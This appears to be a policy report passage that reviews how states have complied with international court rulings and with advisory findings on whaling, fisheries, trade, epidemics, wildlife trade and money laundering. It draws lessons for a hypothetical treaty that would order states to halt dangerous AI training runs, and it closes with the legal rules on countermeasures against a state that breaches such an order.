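The ICJ's 2014 judgment on whaling is the closest example of a court ending a state's research programme. The whaling convention lets a government issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", despite the moratorium on commercial hunting. In 2005 Japan began its second Antarctic programme, JARPA II. It aimed to kill about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year, and it sold the meat. Australia sued in May 2010.

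The judges accepted that JARPA II involved science in a broad sense. They then asked whether its design was reasonable for its stated aims, not whether Japan was secretly running a commercial hunt. Japan could not justify its sample sizes, and it had not changed the research even though its fleet caught far fewer whales than planned. The programme had killed some 3,600 minke whales and produced very little published science. On 31 March 2014 the court ruled by twelve votes to four that the programme fell outside the exemption. It ordered Japan to revoke its permits and grant no more "in pursuance of that programme".

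Japan announced the same day that it would comply, and killed no whales in the Antarctic the following season. But in November 2014 it proposed a new programme, NEWREP-A, with a quota of 333 minke whales a year for twelve years. Experts appointed by the whaling commission were not persuaded that the research required killing whales. In October 2015 Japan told the UN that it would no longer accept the ICJ's jurisdiction over disputes about living resources of the sea, so Australia could not easily sue again. The fleet sailed that December and killed its full quota of 333 whales.

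Japan maintained that it had complied, because the order covered only JARPA II and the court had left room for future permits. Webb nevertheless classified the case as one of no compliance. Japan has the better argument on the order's wording. But the judges had also said they expected Japan to take their reasoning into account before issuing new permits, and Japan hardly did so when it approved a smaller hunt that outside scientists still found unjustified.

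In December 2018 Japan announced that it was leaving the commission. Its membership ended on 30 June 2019, and the next day its ships resumed commercial whaling in Japan's own waters. It also stopped hunting in the Antarctic, where it could no longer rely on the research exemption after leaving the treaty on which the judgment was based. This ended the hunt that Australia had sued to stop, five years after the judgment. The judgment probably contributed, but so did weak demand for whale meat and the cost of sending a fleet so far south.

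If a finding names one model, its developer could copy Japan's response in a week by ending that run and starting another with the same data and chips under a new name. An AI treaty would need to extend each halt to models derived from the named one and to new runs likely to produce the same capability. Those new runs would be hard to define, since broad wording could stop most of the industry and narrow wording would encourage developers to avoid the halt through small design changes.

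### Tuna, a seized ship and the South China Sea

Japan had faced a similar order about southern bluefin tuna. In 1998 it began "experimental fishing" on top of its national quota, arguing that the extra catch would show whether the stock was recovering. Australia and New Zealand saw this as a way around the quota, and on 30 July 1999 they asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea for provisional measures. The tribunal ruled 28 days later. It could not settle the scientific dispute, but thought the parties should act with "prudence and caution" to protect the stock. It told each country to stop experimental fishing unless the others agreed or the catch counted against its quota.

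Japan complied with the order, which lasted less than a year. In August 2000 an arbitral tribunal decided that it had no jurisdiction over the case and revoked the order. By then the parties were negotiating again. This is an encouraging precedent for a halt under scientific uncertainty, but the sacrifice was limited, because Japan kept its ordinary quota and lost only the extra catch.

The wider law of the sea record is the best of the three. Webb counted 15 cases that had reached a final ruling and found that states appeared to have complied with all but one, generally quite fast. She suggested that many of these disputes are technical and raise a single issue, such as a boundary or a detained ship. Her count does not show the considerable resistance in one of them, the *Arctic Sunrise* case. Russia seized this Greenpeace ship in September 2013 after a protest at an Arctic oil platform.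 On 22 November the tribunal ordered Russia to release the ship and the 30 people on board once the Netherlands had posted a bond of €3.6 million.

Russia had refused to take part and did not accept the tribunal's order. It released the crew on bail, then let them go under a general amnesty passed that December, and returned the ship the following summer. Arbitrators later awarded the Netherlands €5.4 million, and in 2019 Russia settled for half that sum. Russia thus did most of what the tribunal ordered, but late and under its own laws. A host state might stop a training run in the same way, citing its own "safety review" while denying that the finding was binding. Other governments should probably accept this if inspectors could confirm that training had stopped.

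The one failure in Webb's count was the South China Sea case, which the Philippines brought against China in January 2013. China refused to take part. In July 2016 the arbitrators found that China's claim to historic rights over most of the sea had no legal basis and that it had violated Philippine fishing rights. They also found that its island-building had unlawfully damaged reefs and encroached on Philippine rights. China declared the award "null and void". It has sometimes let Filipino fishermen return to Scarborough Shoal, but in 2023 Philippine divers cut a 300-metre floating barrier that its coastguard was policing there.

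The timing of the South China Sea case is its most relevant feature for AI. China did most of the island-building while the case was under way, and the Philippines never asked for an interim order to stop it. By July 2016 the artificial islands existed, three of them with runways, and the arbitrators declared them unlawful without specifically ordering China to remove them. A ruling against a finished AI model would have even less effect because a model, unlike an island, can be copied.

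### Trade rulings and the option of paying

The WTO has decided far more disputes than the other two systems. William Davey, a former head of its legal division, put successful implementation at 83% over the first ten years. Bruce Wilson, who later held the same post, reported in 2007 that nearly all losing members had promised to comply and that most had done so. Such counts are usually based on whether the law changed or the winner stopped complaining, so a grudging deal may be counted as compliance.

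Compliance rates also leave out what happens before a ruling takes effect. In March 2002 President Bush imposed tariffs on imported steel. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled against them in November 2003, the European Union threatened to retaliate against $2.2 billion of American goods, and Bush lifted the tariffs on 4 December. The United States complied almost at once, but the tariffs had already protected its steel industry for 20 months. It owed nothing for those months because WTO remedies normally apply only to the future. Similarly, a state that obeyed an order to halt an AI training run just after the run had finished would have an equally good compliance record.

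In 1996 Judith Bello, a former American trade official, argued that WTO rulings do not bind in the usual sense. In her view, a losing government was free to choose between changing its law, offering compensation and accepting retaliation. The trade lawyer John Jackson replied that the loser has a legal duty to comply. He cited the wording of the WTO's dispute rules, under which compensation and retaliation are temporary and full compliance is preferred to both. The rules also expressly exempt governments from having to withdraw measures that harm others without breaking a rule, an exemption that would be pointless if governments never had to withdraw measures that do break one.

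Jackson was right about the law, but states have often behaved as Bello described. After losing a 2000 case about music played in bars and shops, the United States paid $3.3 million for European musicians and kept its law. It later agreed to pay Brazil $147 million a year while it kept cotton subsidies that the WTO had ruled against. The European Union endured ten years of American retaliation to keep its ban on hormone-treated beef. Small countries that win can do less economic harm to a state that refuses to comply. Antigua won a case against the United States over online gambling in 2005 and obtained the right to retaliate, but nearly two decades later it was still asking for a settlement.

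Payment is a tolerable substitute for compliance when the harm is lost trade, but it cannot protect anyone from a model that helps an amateur make a biological weapon. An AI treaty should therefore not let states pay instead of stopping training.

The figures mean less since the Appellate Body stopped working in December 2019, because a government that loses can now appeal and never become obliged to comply, so studies cannot count it as noncompliant. Governments have left roughly 30 disputes unfinished this way. Indonesia appealed in December 2022 after a panel ruled against its ban on exporting nickel ore, on which it had built an industrial strategy, and kept the ban. The United States appealed the next month against rulings on later steel tariffs, arguing that the WTO had no authority to review its national security decisions. It appealed another loss in January 2026, over clean energy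 tax credits.

New WTO complaints fell from 39 in 2018 to ten or fewer a year between 2020 and 2024. Final rulings are still possible between members that agree to arbitrate their appeals. China lost a patent case to the EU this way in July 2025 and had 90 days to comply.

### Powerful states and vital programmes

*Nicaragua v. United States* is the classic case of a great power refusing to stop. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration armed and trained the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, and the CIA mined the country's harbours. Nicaragua sued in April 1984. Within five weeks the ICJ ordered the United States to stop restricting access to the ports, particularly by laying mines. That part of the order required little of the United States, which had already ended the mining after an outcry in Congress.

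The Contra programme was different because the administration considered it vital to containing the Soviet Union. When the ICJ decided that it had jurisdiction, the United States withdrew from the case in January 1985 and that October ended its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction. On 27 June 1986 the court ruled that arming the Contras was unlawful and that the United States must stop. Congress approved another $100 million for the Contras that year. When Nicaragua asked the Security Council to call for compliance, the United States vetoed the resolution. Garay and colleagues point out that the Council has never enforced an ICJ judgment.

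Congress ended American military aid to the Contras in 1988 by refusing to renew it, after the Iran–Contra scandal and a Central American peace plan. Opponents of the aid had cited the judgment, but there is little sign that it changed the deciding votes. In 1991, a Nicaraguan government friendlier to the United States dropped the country's claim for compensation.

France had behaved much the same way over its nuclear tests. In June 1973 the ICJ told it to avoid tests that dropped fallout on Australia and New Zealand. France stayed away from the court and exploded more bombs in the atmosphere that summer and the next. It then announced that it would test underground in future, and the judges closed the case because Australia and New Zealand had got what they wanted. France gave up atmospheric tests, which had angered its neighbours most, once its engineers no longer needed them. It kept testing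 underground until 1996.

The political scientist Graham Allison argued in 2016 that no permanent member of the Security Council had ever accepted an international court's ruling that, in the state's own view, infringed its sovereignty or security. This is hard to disprove, because a government that obeys a ruling can decide that it did not infringe the state's sovereignty or security. The claim fits the United States in 1986, China in 2016 and Russia in 2022. Permanent members have obeyed when less was at stake, as the United States did over steel in 2003. Weaker states have also refused to comply. Kenya rejected a sea boundary with Somalia in 2021, and Iran defied the Security Council's orders on enrichment. But weaker states are more exposed to pressure, and all the states that Webb counts as fully complying are small or medium-sized.

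Governments that lose also tend to withdraw the consent that exposed them to the ruling. The United States left the protocol that had allowed the death penalty cases to be brought against it in 2005, even as President Bush was trying to carry out the latest judgment. Colombia quit a regional treaty on settling disputes eight days after a 2012 ruling gave Nicaragua a large area of sea. Like Japan, both governments at least partly obeyed or tried to obey a ruling while acting to prevent another. A major power might likewise withdraw its consent after an AI agency first orders it to halt training, which would leave the agency unable to order another halt.

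### How close the cases come to a training run

The table lists the cases in which a court or tribunal told a state to stop or undo something, with the time from the request to the ruling.

| Case | What the state had to stop or undo | Time to ruling | Importance to the state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern bluefin tuna | Experimental fishing | 28 days | Low | Japan stopped |
| *Arctic Sunrise* | Detaining a ship and its crew | About a month | Low to moderate | Russia released both, under its own laws |
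| Whaling | A research programme | 46 months | Moderate, mostly political | Japan stopped, then began a new programme |
| US steel tariffs | Tariffs | About 20 months | Moderate | The United States stopped |
| *Nicaragua* | Arming rebels | 26 months | High | The United States continued |
| South China Sea | Blocking fishermen (the islands were already built) | 42 months | High | China rejected the award |
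| Ukraine | An invasion | 18 days | Very high | Russia continued |

The fast orders show that a court can act before a training run ends. If a case were filed on 9 April 2027, the court would have issued its order by 27 April at the speed of the Ukraine case and by 7 May at the speed of the tuna case, both before the run ends on 8 June. But speed did not make states obey, and in this small group of cases, what a state stood to lose predicts whether it obeyed much better than how quickly the order came. The cases are also an unusual sample, since states choose which disputes to take to court.

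An order to halt AI training would be most like the tuna and whaling orders in substance. Each concerned a programme that Japan defended as research, on evidence that scientists disputed, and could have restarted if the judges had been wrong. But the stakes of a frontier model are closer to those of the Contras or the South China Sea, at least for a government that believes AI will decide its rivalry with another power. A government would probably believe this more strongly of a model that can carry out AI research than of one whose dangerous skill is helping amateurs make a pathogen, which a host state has its own reasons to fear. The record therefore gives some hope that a state would comply with a halt over biological weapons, but very little that it would comply with one over automated research.

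Training is also much harder to see than anything in the table. Campaigners filmed the whaling fleet, satellites photographed the islands as they grew, and customs officers have to know about a tariff to apply it. A data centre uses much the same power whether its chips are training the forbidden model or serving customers. Fishing, the subject of the tuna dispute, comes closest to this problem. In 2006 independent reviewers compared Japan's market records with its reported catches and concluded that its fleet had probably exceeded its southern bluefin quota for about twenty years. Japan disputed the estimates but accepted a quota cut of about half. It had obeyed the 1999 order on experimental fishing, which everyone could watch, while its ordinary catch was apparently far above the limit.

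## How states have treated advisory findings

States are free to ignore many of the findings they receive from international experts and judges on epidemics, fish catches, wildlife trade, money laundering and international law. They have followed this advice much more closely in some fields than in others.

### Border closures against WHO's advice

WHO declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa an international emergency on 8 August 2014 and advised against general travel bans. *Countries’ response to WHO’s travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak* (Rhymer and Speare, 2016) examines what governments then did. Rhymer and Speare searched official websites in March and April 2015, then travel and news sites, and emailed embassies when a government's response was unclear. They found usable information on 187 of the 196 states bound by the International Health Regulations.

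Of these, 58 (31%) had exceeded or disregarded the advice. Forty-three refused entry to foreigners who had recently been in a country with widespread Ebola. Eight demanded a medical certificate, six imposed quarantine, and one turned away citizens of the affected countries but admitted other foreigners who had worked there. Only one of 53 states in WHO's European region banned entry, compared with 15 of 35 in the Americas. Australia stopped processing visas for people from the affected countries but insisted this was not a travel ban.

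The count is probably too low for the peak of the outbreak, because Rhymer and Speare looked seven months after the declaration, when some governments had relaxed their rules. They also recorded announced rules rather than what border officers did. But the Regulations allow stricter measures under certain conditions, so some of the 58 may have acted lawfully. WHO's emergency committee used a narrower test and counted 34 countries with disproportionate measures at one meeting, according to *WHO committee says Ebola remains public health emergency* in Infection Control Today.

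States that ignored WHO's advice faced no clear penalty, since WHO relied on peer pressure and publicity. Some of their measures also protected poorly against Ebola. Afghanistan required travellers to have a certificate that they were free of the virus, but symptoms can take 21 days to appear, and a test may not detect the virus until the third day of illness.

Governments had behaved similarly in earlier outbreaks. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, WHO advised four times against closing borders or limiting travel. Yet half of the 56 countries that answered a WHO survey told their citizens to avoid affected states, and two closed their borders to people from those states, according to *Outbreak Related Travel Restrictions*, a briefing note in the Geneva Graduate Institute's repository. *Provoking Barriers* (Worsnop, 2019) describes 33 countries that imposed stricter measures against cholera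 in 1965 than the international rules of the time allowed. It also argues that the 2014 emergency declaration may itself have provoked some of the Ebola restrictions, because governments took it as a sign that the danger was serious.

Covid-19 led to far more defiance. On 30 January 2020, WHO declared an emergency and recommended no restrictions on travel or trade. By 7 February it had identified 72 countries that were restricting travel, only 23 of which had officially reported doing so. By 20 April, the UN's tourism agency had found restrictions in all 217 destinations it tracked, though by then the virus was almost everywhere and WHO's advice had softened. Whether the original advice was right is also debatable. In a 2020 modelling study in *Science*, Chinazzi and colleagues estimated that even a 90% cut in travel to and from mainland China would only modestly slow the epidemic unless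 people also reduced transmission at home. New Zealand restricted travel and reduced transmission at home, and it kept the virus out for long periods.

States again restricted travel when Ebola returned in 2026. WHO declared an emergency on 17 May over an outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. Five days later, WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) advised other states against suspending flights or denying entry to travellers from the two countries. It also asked governments to report any measure affecting international traffic. *Africa CDC Chief Condemns Ebola Travel Restrictions and Broken Aid Promises* (Cullinan, 2026) quotes the head of Africa CDC, the African Union's health agency, as saying that 15 countries had imposed restrictions by 28 May. The United States was the first to ban travellers from Congo, Uganda and South Sudan, although South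 Sudan had not recorded a case. Canada, the Bahamas, Jordan and Bahrain followed. Reuters' *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises* (2026) reported that by July the United States was also blocking some of its own citizens.

European governments mostly acted in line with the advice. *Screening and monitoring of travellers returning from countries affected by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) compared their policies and found that they had largely converged on monitoring people according to their exposure, without routine border screening.

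Some of the bans lasted for months. In early November, Africa CDC called on Saudi Arabia to lift its restrictions on Kenya, which had confirmed an imported case (allAfrica, *Africa CDC Stands With Kenya*, 2026). Later that month, Qatar dropped its restrictions on Uganda after sustained Ugandan diplomacy, according to allAfrica's *Africa CDC Welcomes Qatar's Decision to Lift Ebola-Related Travel and Visa Restrictions* (2026). The emergency continued, with more than 12,000 cases and 5,900 deaths reported in Congo by 24 November, and WHO still wanted to avoid unnecessary interference with flights (Xinhua, *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research*, 2026).

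In all these outbreaks, the governments that ignored the experts were more cautious than the experts advised. Turning foreigners away does a government little political harm at home and reassures voters. After a trigger finding, other states might similarly ban the model from their markets, even if the Agency had advised only a halt. The host state would have the opposite incentive, because stopping would hurt its own developer.

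### Catch limits above the scientific advice

In the north-east Atlantic, the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), an intergovernmental scientific body, advises on how much of each fish stock fleets can safely catch. Fisheries ministers then set the legal limits each year, which are costly to their own countries' fishing industries and may be higher than ICES advises.

In *Landing the Blame* (2016), Griffin Carpenter and colleagues compared the European Union's fishing limits from 2001 to 2015 with the scientific advice. Ministers set about seven in ten limits above the advice. The average excess was 20% over the whole period, but it fell from 33% in 2001 to 7% in 2015, so the advice gained influence. The comparison doesn't show why, but one possible reason is that EU governments were adopting targets for sustainable fishing, which a 2013 law required them to meet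 by 2020.

Those figures are old, but governments still set limits above the advice for important stocks. For 2026, ICES advised catching no cod in the North Sea and neighbouring waters. The EU, Norway and Britain cut the limit by 44% instead. They did so because boats that fish for haddock and whiting also catch cod, and a zero limit could have closed those fisheries too. In 2024, the European Court of Justice accepted a similar reason when it upheld earlier EU limits for stocks on which ICES had advised zero catch.

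Mackerel is a worse case because the governments that share the stock can't agree on how to divide it. For years each set its own quota, and together the quotas exceeded the advice. For 2025, ICES advised a catch of at most 576,958 tonnes and expected fleets to land about 755,000. For 2026 it advised 174,357 tonnes, 70% less. In December 2025, Britain, Norway, Iceland and the Faroe Islands agreed, without the EU, on 299,010 tonnes, which was 48% below the previous year's advice but 71% above the new advice.

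Each government knew that a neighbour's fleet could catch much of the fish its own boats left in the sea. Buyers put some pressure on the governments. In 2019, the Marine Stewardship Council, which certifies sustainable seafood, suspended its label for the stock, but the overfishing continued. The governments' exact quotas were public throughout, so secrecy cannot explain the overfishing.

### Suspending wildlife trade

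Exporting states have been more responsive under CITES, the 1973 convention on trade in endangered species. If a state lacks adequate wildlife laws or fails to report its trade or tackle smuggling, the convention's Standing Committee can recommend that all parties stop trading with it in some or all of the covered species. The recommendation is not binding, but the convention lets parties apply stricter rules than its own, and large importers usually act on the recommendation.

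Some suspensions worked much faster than others. The committee recommended one against Thailand in April 1991, Thailand passed a new wildlife law, and the suspension was lifted a year later. Italy took about eight months in 1992 and 1993. The United Arab Emirates held out from 1985 to 1990 and left the convention for part of that time. Suspensions against Somalia and Djibouti began in 2004 and were still in force more than fifteen years later. Rosalind Reeve, a lawyer who reviewed the first two decades of suspensions in 2006, judged them generally effective at getting states to pass laws and file reports. The cases listed here are the better-known ones, so a success rate calculated from them would be unreliable.

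The threat of a trade suspension can be enough to make a state act. In 2014 the committee gave Thailand until the following March to control its ivory market or face a suspension that would also have covered its orchid exports. Thailand passed an ivory law within months. Surveyors from TRAFFIC, a group that monitors the wildlife trade, had counted more than 14,000 ivory products on sale in Bangkok in late 2013. In mid-2016 they found fewer than 300.

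Mexico's case was less encouraging. The vaquita porpoise had been reduced to about ten animals by gillnets set illegally for totoaba, a fish whose swim bladder sells for a high price in China. On 27 March 2023, the CITES secretariat announced a suspension of commercial trade with Mexico in all the species the convention covers. This led Mexico to submit an adequate plan, and the secretariat lifted the suspension on 13 April, but illegal fishing continued in the vaquita's habitat.

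A rich country can also comply by moving its activity. In October 2018 the Standing Committee found that Japan was breaking the convention by bringing home sei whale meat from its research hunt on the high seas. Japan agreed to stop issuing the necessary permits and avoided a suspension. When it moved its whaling to its own waters the following year, the rule on landings from the high seas no longer applied. If a halt covered only training abroad or only commercial training, a developer could do something similar.

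### A blacklist that banks enforce

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is not based on a treaty, but it has probably changed more national laws than any other advisory body. The G7 countries founded it in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it later took on terrorist financing. It publishes 40 recommendations, sends evaluators to check how countries apply them, and keeps two public lists. Countries on the "grey list" have serious weaknesses but have agreed to a plan to fix them. The FATF calls on governments to order extra checks or countermeasures for countries on the blacklist, which at the end of 2025 were Iran, North Korea and Myanmar.

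In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), the political scientist Julia Morse examined when countries made terrorist financing a crime in the way the FATF recommends, and found that listing significantly increased the number that did so. Foreign banks see dealing with a listed country as riskier, so they ask more questions about each payment, lend less or close accounts. The higher costs give the country's government a reason to change its law. The effect is strongest on countries that compete for foreign money.

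In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold used data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017 to estimate that grey-listing reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. The true figure could be smaller, because the effect of the listing is hard to separate from that of the scandals and weak institutions that led to it.

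By early 2025 the FATF had publicly named more than 110 countries, and about three-quarters had made enough reforms to leave the process. Some of these reforms went beyond legislation. Pakistan completed 34 agreed actions between 2018 and 2022, and during that time its courts convicted Hafiz Saeed, founder of the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba, of terrorist financing. But Morse measured whether countries had passed a law, which a government can do without enforcing it.

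The banks are acting partly because the law requires them to. EU law, for example, requires European banks to make extra checks on business with countries the EU considers high-risk, and the EU largely follows the FATF's lists. The lists are advice to the countries named on them, but other governments have turned them into duties for their own banks.

### Advisory opinions of the International Court of Justice

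The ICJ gives UN bodies non-binding advisory opinions on legal questions. An opinion is easiest to follow when the body that asked for it can carry it out. In 1960, the court advised that the shipping organisation now called the IMO had wrongly left Liberia and Panama off its safety committee. The next year, the organisation dissolved the committee and elected a new one that included both countries.

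The court had less influence over great powers. In 1962 it advised that the costs of two peacekeeping missions were UN expenses, which members must share. France and the Soviet Union still refused to pay for missions they opposed. Under the UN Charter, a member that falls two years behind on its contributions loses its vote in the General Assembly, and the United States threatened to invoke this rule. The Assembly avoided formal votes for almost a whole session to postpone a confrontation, and in August 1965 the United States stopped pressing for the rule to be applied.

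The Chagos opinion has come much closer to changing a major power's policy. Britain separated these Indian Ocean islands from Mauritius in 1965, before Mauritian independence, and evicted as many as 2,000 people so that the United States could build a base on the largest island, Diego Garcia. On 25 February 2019, the ICJ advised by 13 votes to one that the separation had been unlawful and that Britain must end its administration as rapidly as possible. The General Assembly then demanded that Britain withdraw within six months. Britain replied that the opinion was only advisory and let the deadline pass.

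Others acted on the opinion. In 2021 an international tribunal deciding a sea boundary between Mauritius and the Maldives treated Mauritius as sovereign over the islands, and the UN's postal agency stopped recognising the territory's British stamps. Britain and Mauritius began negotiations in 2022. The British government feared that further court rulings could endanger the base, according to Anadolu's *British premier seeks to ‘recast’ UK-Mauritius deal over Chagos Islands*.

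Britain and Mauritius signed a treaty in May 2025. Mauritius would gain sovereignty over the Chagos Islands, and Britain would lease back Diego Garcia for at least 99 years, paying at least £120 million a year (ABC News, *What to know about the deal by Britain to surrender the Chagos*, 2026). The treaty also provides a £40 million trust fund for the islanders and settles all of Mauritius's claims over the islands (Library of Congress, 2025).

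Britain has still not ratified the Chagos treaty. In January 2026 the government postponed a debate in the House of Lords after Conservatives argued that ratification would breach a 1966 agreement with the United States. Chatham House's *UK ratification of the Chagos Archipelago treaty will not violate international law* (2026) rejected that argument. President Trump had earlier supported the deal, but that month he called it "an act of GREAT STUPIDITY". He was angry with Britain over Greenland, and later over its refusal to let American forces use the island for offensive operations against Iran, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *Has Mauritius Lost Its Agency in the Chagos Deal?* (2026). The bill to carry out the treaty was not passed before the parliamentary session ended in May.

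In an answer dated 7 September, the government did not commit to bringing the bill back, according to UK Parliament's *Chagos Islands* (2026). Later that month, Defence Secretary Wes Streeting said Britain "can't go ahead without American support", ABC News reported. In early November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham wanted to "recast the arrangement" and agreed with Mauritius to work on a shared plan by the end of the year, according to Anadolu. Britain still administers the islands, almost eight years after the opinion.

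### Why some advice worked

The table compares the conditions under which states received the advice.

| Advice | Who makes refusal costly | What outsiders can see | Cost of following the advice | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO advice against travel bans | Almost nobody | Announced border rules | Mostly domestic political risk | Many states ignored it |
| Fishing limits | Some seafood buyers | Quotas, and most landings | High for the fleet | Partial cuts |
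| CITES suspensions | Importing states | Laws and plans, but not all smuggling | Usually low | New laws and plans |
| FATF lists | Banks and the governments that regulate them | Laws, prosecutions and evaluators' reports | Moderate | Reform in about three-quarters of cases |
| Chagos opinion | UN bodies and tribunals, until the United States opposed the deal | Everything important | Moderate, because the base would stay | A signed treaty, not in force |

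States' responses seem to have depended most on what outsiders did. States responded best when refusing to comply cut them off from buyers or banks, and badly when WHO could only express disapproval. But this compares a few very different fields, and the states with the most to lose from a listing often had the easiest reforms to make.

A halt on AI training could not rely on markets to supply this pressure. Banks learn from a FATF listing that their money is at risk, whereas investors would learn from a finding that a model can carry out AI research that its developer has something extremely valuable. The finding might therefore attract money to the company, unless governments had already passed laws that would bar the model from their markets or cut off its supply of chips. A finding about biological weapons would attract less money, because it points to lawsuits and regulation rather than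 a better product, but the same model might also be excellent at legitimate biology.

Timing is also a problem. A country typically spends two or three years on the grey list, and banks can restore its access when it reforms. The developer in the running example needs only 60 more days from 9 April, so outside pressure would probably come too late.

The travel bans and mackerel quotas were public, but that helped only when somebody was prepared to act on them. Visible compliance can also replace actual compliance, as it did when Mexico got its suspension lifted with a plan. Because training is so hard to see, an agency might judge a host state by its statutes and written promises, which the host could provide while the training run continued. The agency should require an inspection before it lifts a listing.

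Most of the advice that states followed also required them to give up fairly little. Passing a law against terrorist financing takes effort but does not close a major industry, and Britain expected to keep its base. Iran also had relatively little to give up when it suspended enrichment after the IAEA Board's request in 2003, because its programme was still small. Halting a frontier model would mean giving up far more.

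Competition can encourage governments to follow advisory findings or to ignore them. A country on the grey list loses business to neighbours that are not on it, which gives it a reason to comply. In the mackerel dispute, a government that followed the scientists' advice would have left more fish for governments that did not. A halt on a model that can carry out AI research looks much more like the mackerel dispute, because a rival that kept training would benefit. Even if findings were issued against both countries' models at once, the countries would still have to settle how large a cut each should make, a question that has divided the mackerel states for years. Advice about biological weapons is more likely to be followed, because a state has its own reasons to stop.

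### Would a listing move the United States or China?

The FATF has succeeded mainly with states that need foreign money more than the rest of the world needs them, which is an objection to using it as a model. In December 2016, FATF evaluators gave the United States the lowest possible rating on rules for identifying companies' real owners, but the FATF did not put the country on its grey list. Congress passed a disclosure law in January 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 over the invasion of Ukraine, yet through 2025 it declined Ukraine's requests to put Russia on the blacklist. Its members decide by consensus, so a powerful state's allies can block action against it.

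Wealth alone does not determine which states comply with advisory findings. Italy acted under pressure from CITES, and Turkey, a member of both the FATF and the G20, spent nearly three years on the FATF's grey list before it had done enough to leave in 2024. Both countries depended on banks and buyers that others controlled. The United States also depends on others, since its AI companies use chips made in Taiwan with Dutch machines. But Taiwan relies on American military support and the Netherlands is an American ally, so neither is likely to cut off supplies because of an advisory finding, especially since the Chagos treaty stalled over a much smaller issue.

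China is more exposed to a chip embargo, but the United States has restricted China's access to the most advanced chips since October 2022 for strategic reasons, so it can't threaten to withhold them. Similarly, Iran and North Korea have stayed on the blacklist because sanctions had already cut them off from most foreign banks, which left them with less to lose. A chip embargo would give China a reason to stop a training run only if China could expect sales to resume when it complied.

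An advisory finding could still impose costs on developers in the United States. If a developer kept training after international experts published evidence of a dangerous capability, and someone later used the model to cause harm, the victims' lawyers would cite the warning as proof that the company knew the risk. Insurers might raise premiums or refuse to cover the model, and directors might worry about shareholder lawsuits. This pressure would not depend on any foreign government, but it would be weak if the company kept the model for its own research and nobody could trace a harm to it.

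The two countries also have leverage over each other. The United States has its chip designers, and China refines most of the rare earths that manufacturers of electronics and weapons need. In 2025, each restricted exports to the other and then relaxed some of its controls in a truce. Either could in principle punish the other for ignoring a finding, but the punished government would find it hard to believe that its main rival was enforcing scientific advice rather than trying to win the race, particularly if the rival's own developers were still training.

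## What binding force adds in law and in behaviour

When a government ignores a binding finding, other states can respond in ways the law otherwise forbids. Researchers have argued for thirty years about whether binding force also makes governments more likely to comply, which here would mean stopping a training run.

### What other states may do after a breach

The International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) is the standard statement of the rules. The Commission is a group of lawyers whom the UN General Assembly elects to codify international law. The 2001 articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat many of them as customary law.

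Suppose the host state in the running example has joined the treaty. The finding of 9 April 2027 obliges it to stop the run by 12 April, but the state lets training continue. Under Articles 30 and 31, it must end the breach and make full reparation. Reparation begins with restoring the earlier situation, unless this is impossible or the burden would far outweigh the benefit. For a training run, that would most naturally mean deleting every version of the model saved after 12 April. Other states could still have a claim on 9 June, when there is no training left to stop. The claim would be much less useful if someone had leaked the model, because deletion could not undo the leak.

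An injured state may also take countermeasures by withholding something it owes the host, even if what it withholds has nothing to do with AI. In 1978 France stopped the airline Pan Am from switching to a smaller aircraft in London on its way to Paris, and the United States moved to bar some Air France flights to Los Angeles. Arbitrators accepted the American response. A state could similarly suspend the host's landing rights in response to an unlawful training run.

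Before taking countermeasures, the injured state must demand that the host comply, notify it of the planned measures and offer to negotiate, though it may take urgent steps to preserve its rights. Countermeasures must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible, and must end once the host has stopped the breach and made reparation. Article 50 rules out force, so a military strike on the data centre could not be a lawful countermeasure, whatever the breach. A state that takes countermeasures after misjudging the facts breaks the law itself. A conclusive finding lowers this risk because it settles whether the model has the capability, but the host may still argue that it did its best to stop the developer.

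If the finding is only advice, other states are mostly limited to retorsion, meaning unfriendly acts that break no obligation. The International Law Commission's draft commentary (2001) gives as examples embargoes, the withdrawal of voluntary aid and limits on diplomatic contact. The difference between a binding finding and an advisory one is smaller than it sounds, because a state that never promised to sell chips to the host can stop selling them in either case. Countermeasures help most when a state's best leverage is something it has promised, such as market access or flights.

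A court can't rule on a breach unless the states have consented to its jurisdiction. If the treaty contains that consent and a state defies a binding finding, the court has a clear question to decide. If the finding is only advisory, the claimant would have to rely on a lesser duty, such as the duty of due regard that Japan failed to meet over whaling.

### Which states count as injured

A treaty duty to stop training runs is owed to all the parties together. Under Article 42, a breach injures a party if it specially affects that party, or if it radically changes the position of every party other than the one in breach. Lawyers usually apply the second test to disarmament treaties, because each state disarms on condition that the others do.

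A halt on a model that can carry out AI research fits that description well. If one party keeps training, the others lose much of their reason to hold back their own developers, so each could probably take countermeasures. A halt prompted by biological weapons risk fits less well, because the other parties still have reason to stop dangerous runs after one party breaches. Unless the breach specially affected them, they would have to rely on Article 48, which lets any party demand that the breach end and claim reparation for the victims when the duty protects a collective interest.

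Whether those parties may also take countermeasures is disputed. The Commission called such cases "controversial" and avoided the question in Article 54, which preserves the parties' right to take "lawful measures" without specifying which measures are lawful. The question has stayed unsettled since 2001, according to Just Security, a law website. In 2019 Estonia's president argued that states could take countermeasures to help the victim of a cyberattack, and four months later France's defence ministry took the opposite view.

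The largest test so far concerns the $280 billion in Russian state assets that the G7 countries froze after the invasion of Ukraine. Buatte (2026), in *From Deep Freeze to Seize*, argued that countermeasures give those countries their best legal case for confiscating the money. The US Congress authorised confiscation of the part held in American institutions, but Just Security reported that legal objections had stalled European plans to lend against the rest. Confiscation is also hard to reconcile with the rule that countermeasures should be reversible.

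An AI treaty could avoid most of this dispute, because Article 55 lets special rules that states agree among themselves override the general ones. Negotiators could write that any party may respond to a breach of the halt, and list the permitted responses.

### Why high compliance can prove little

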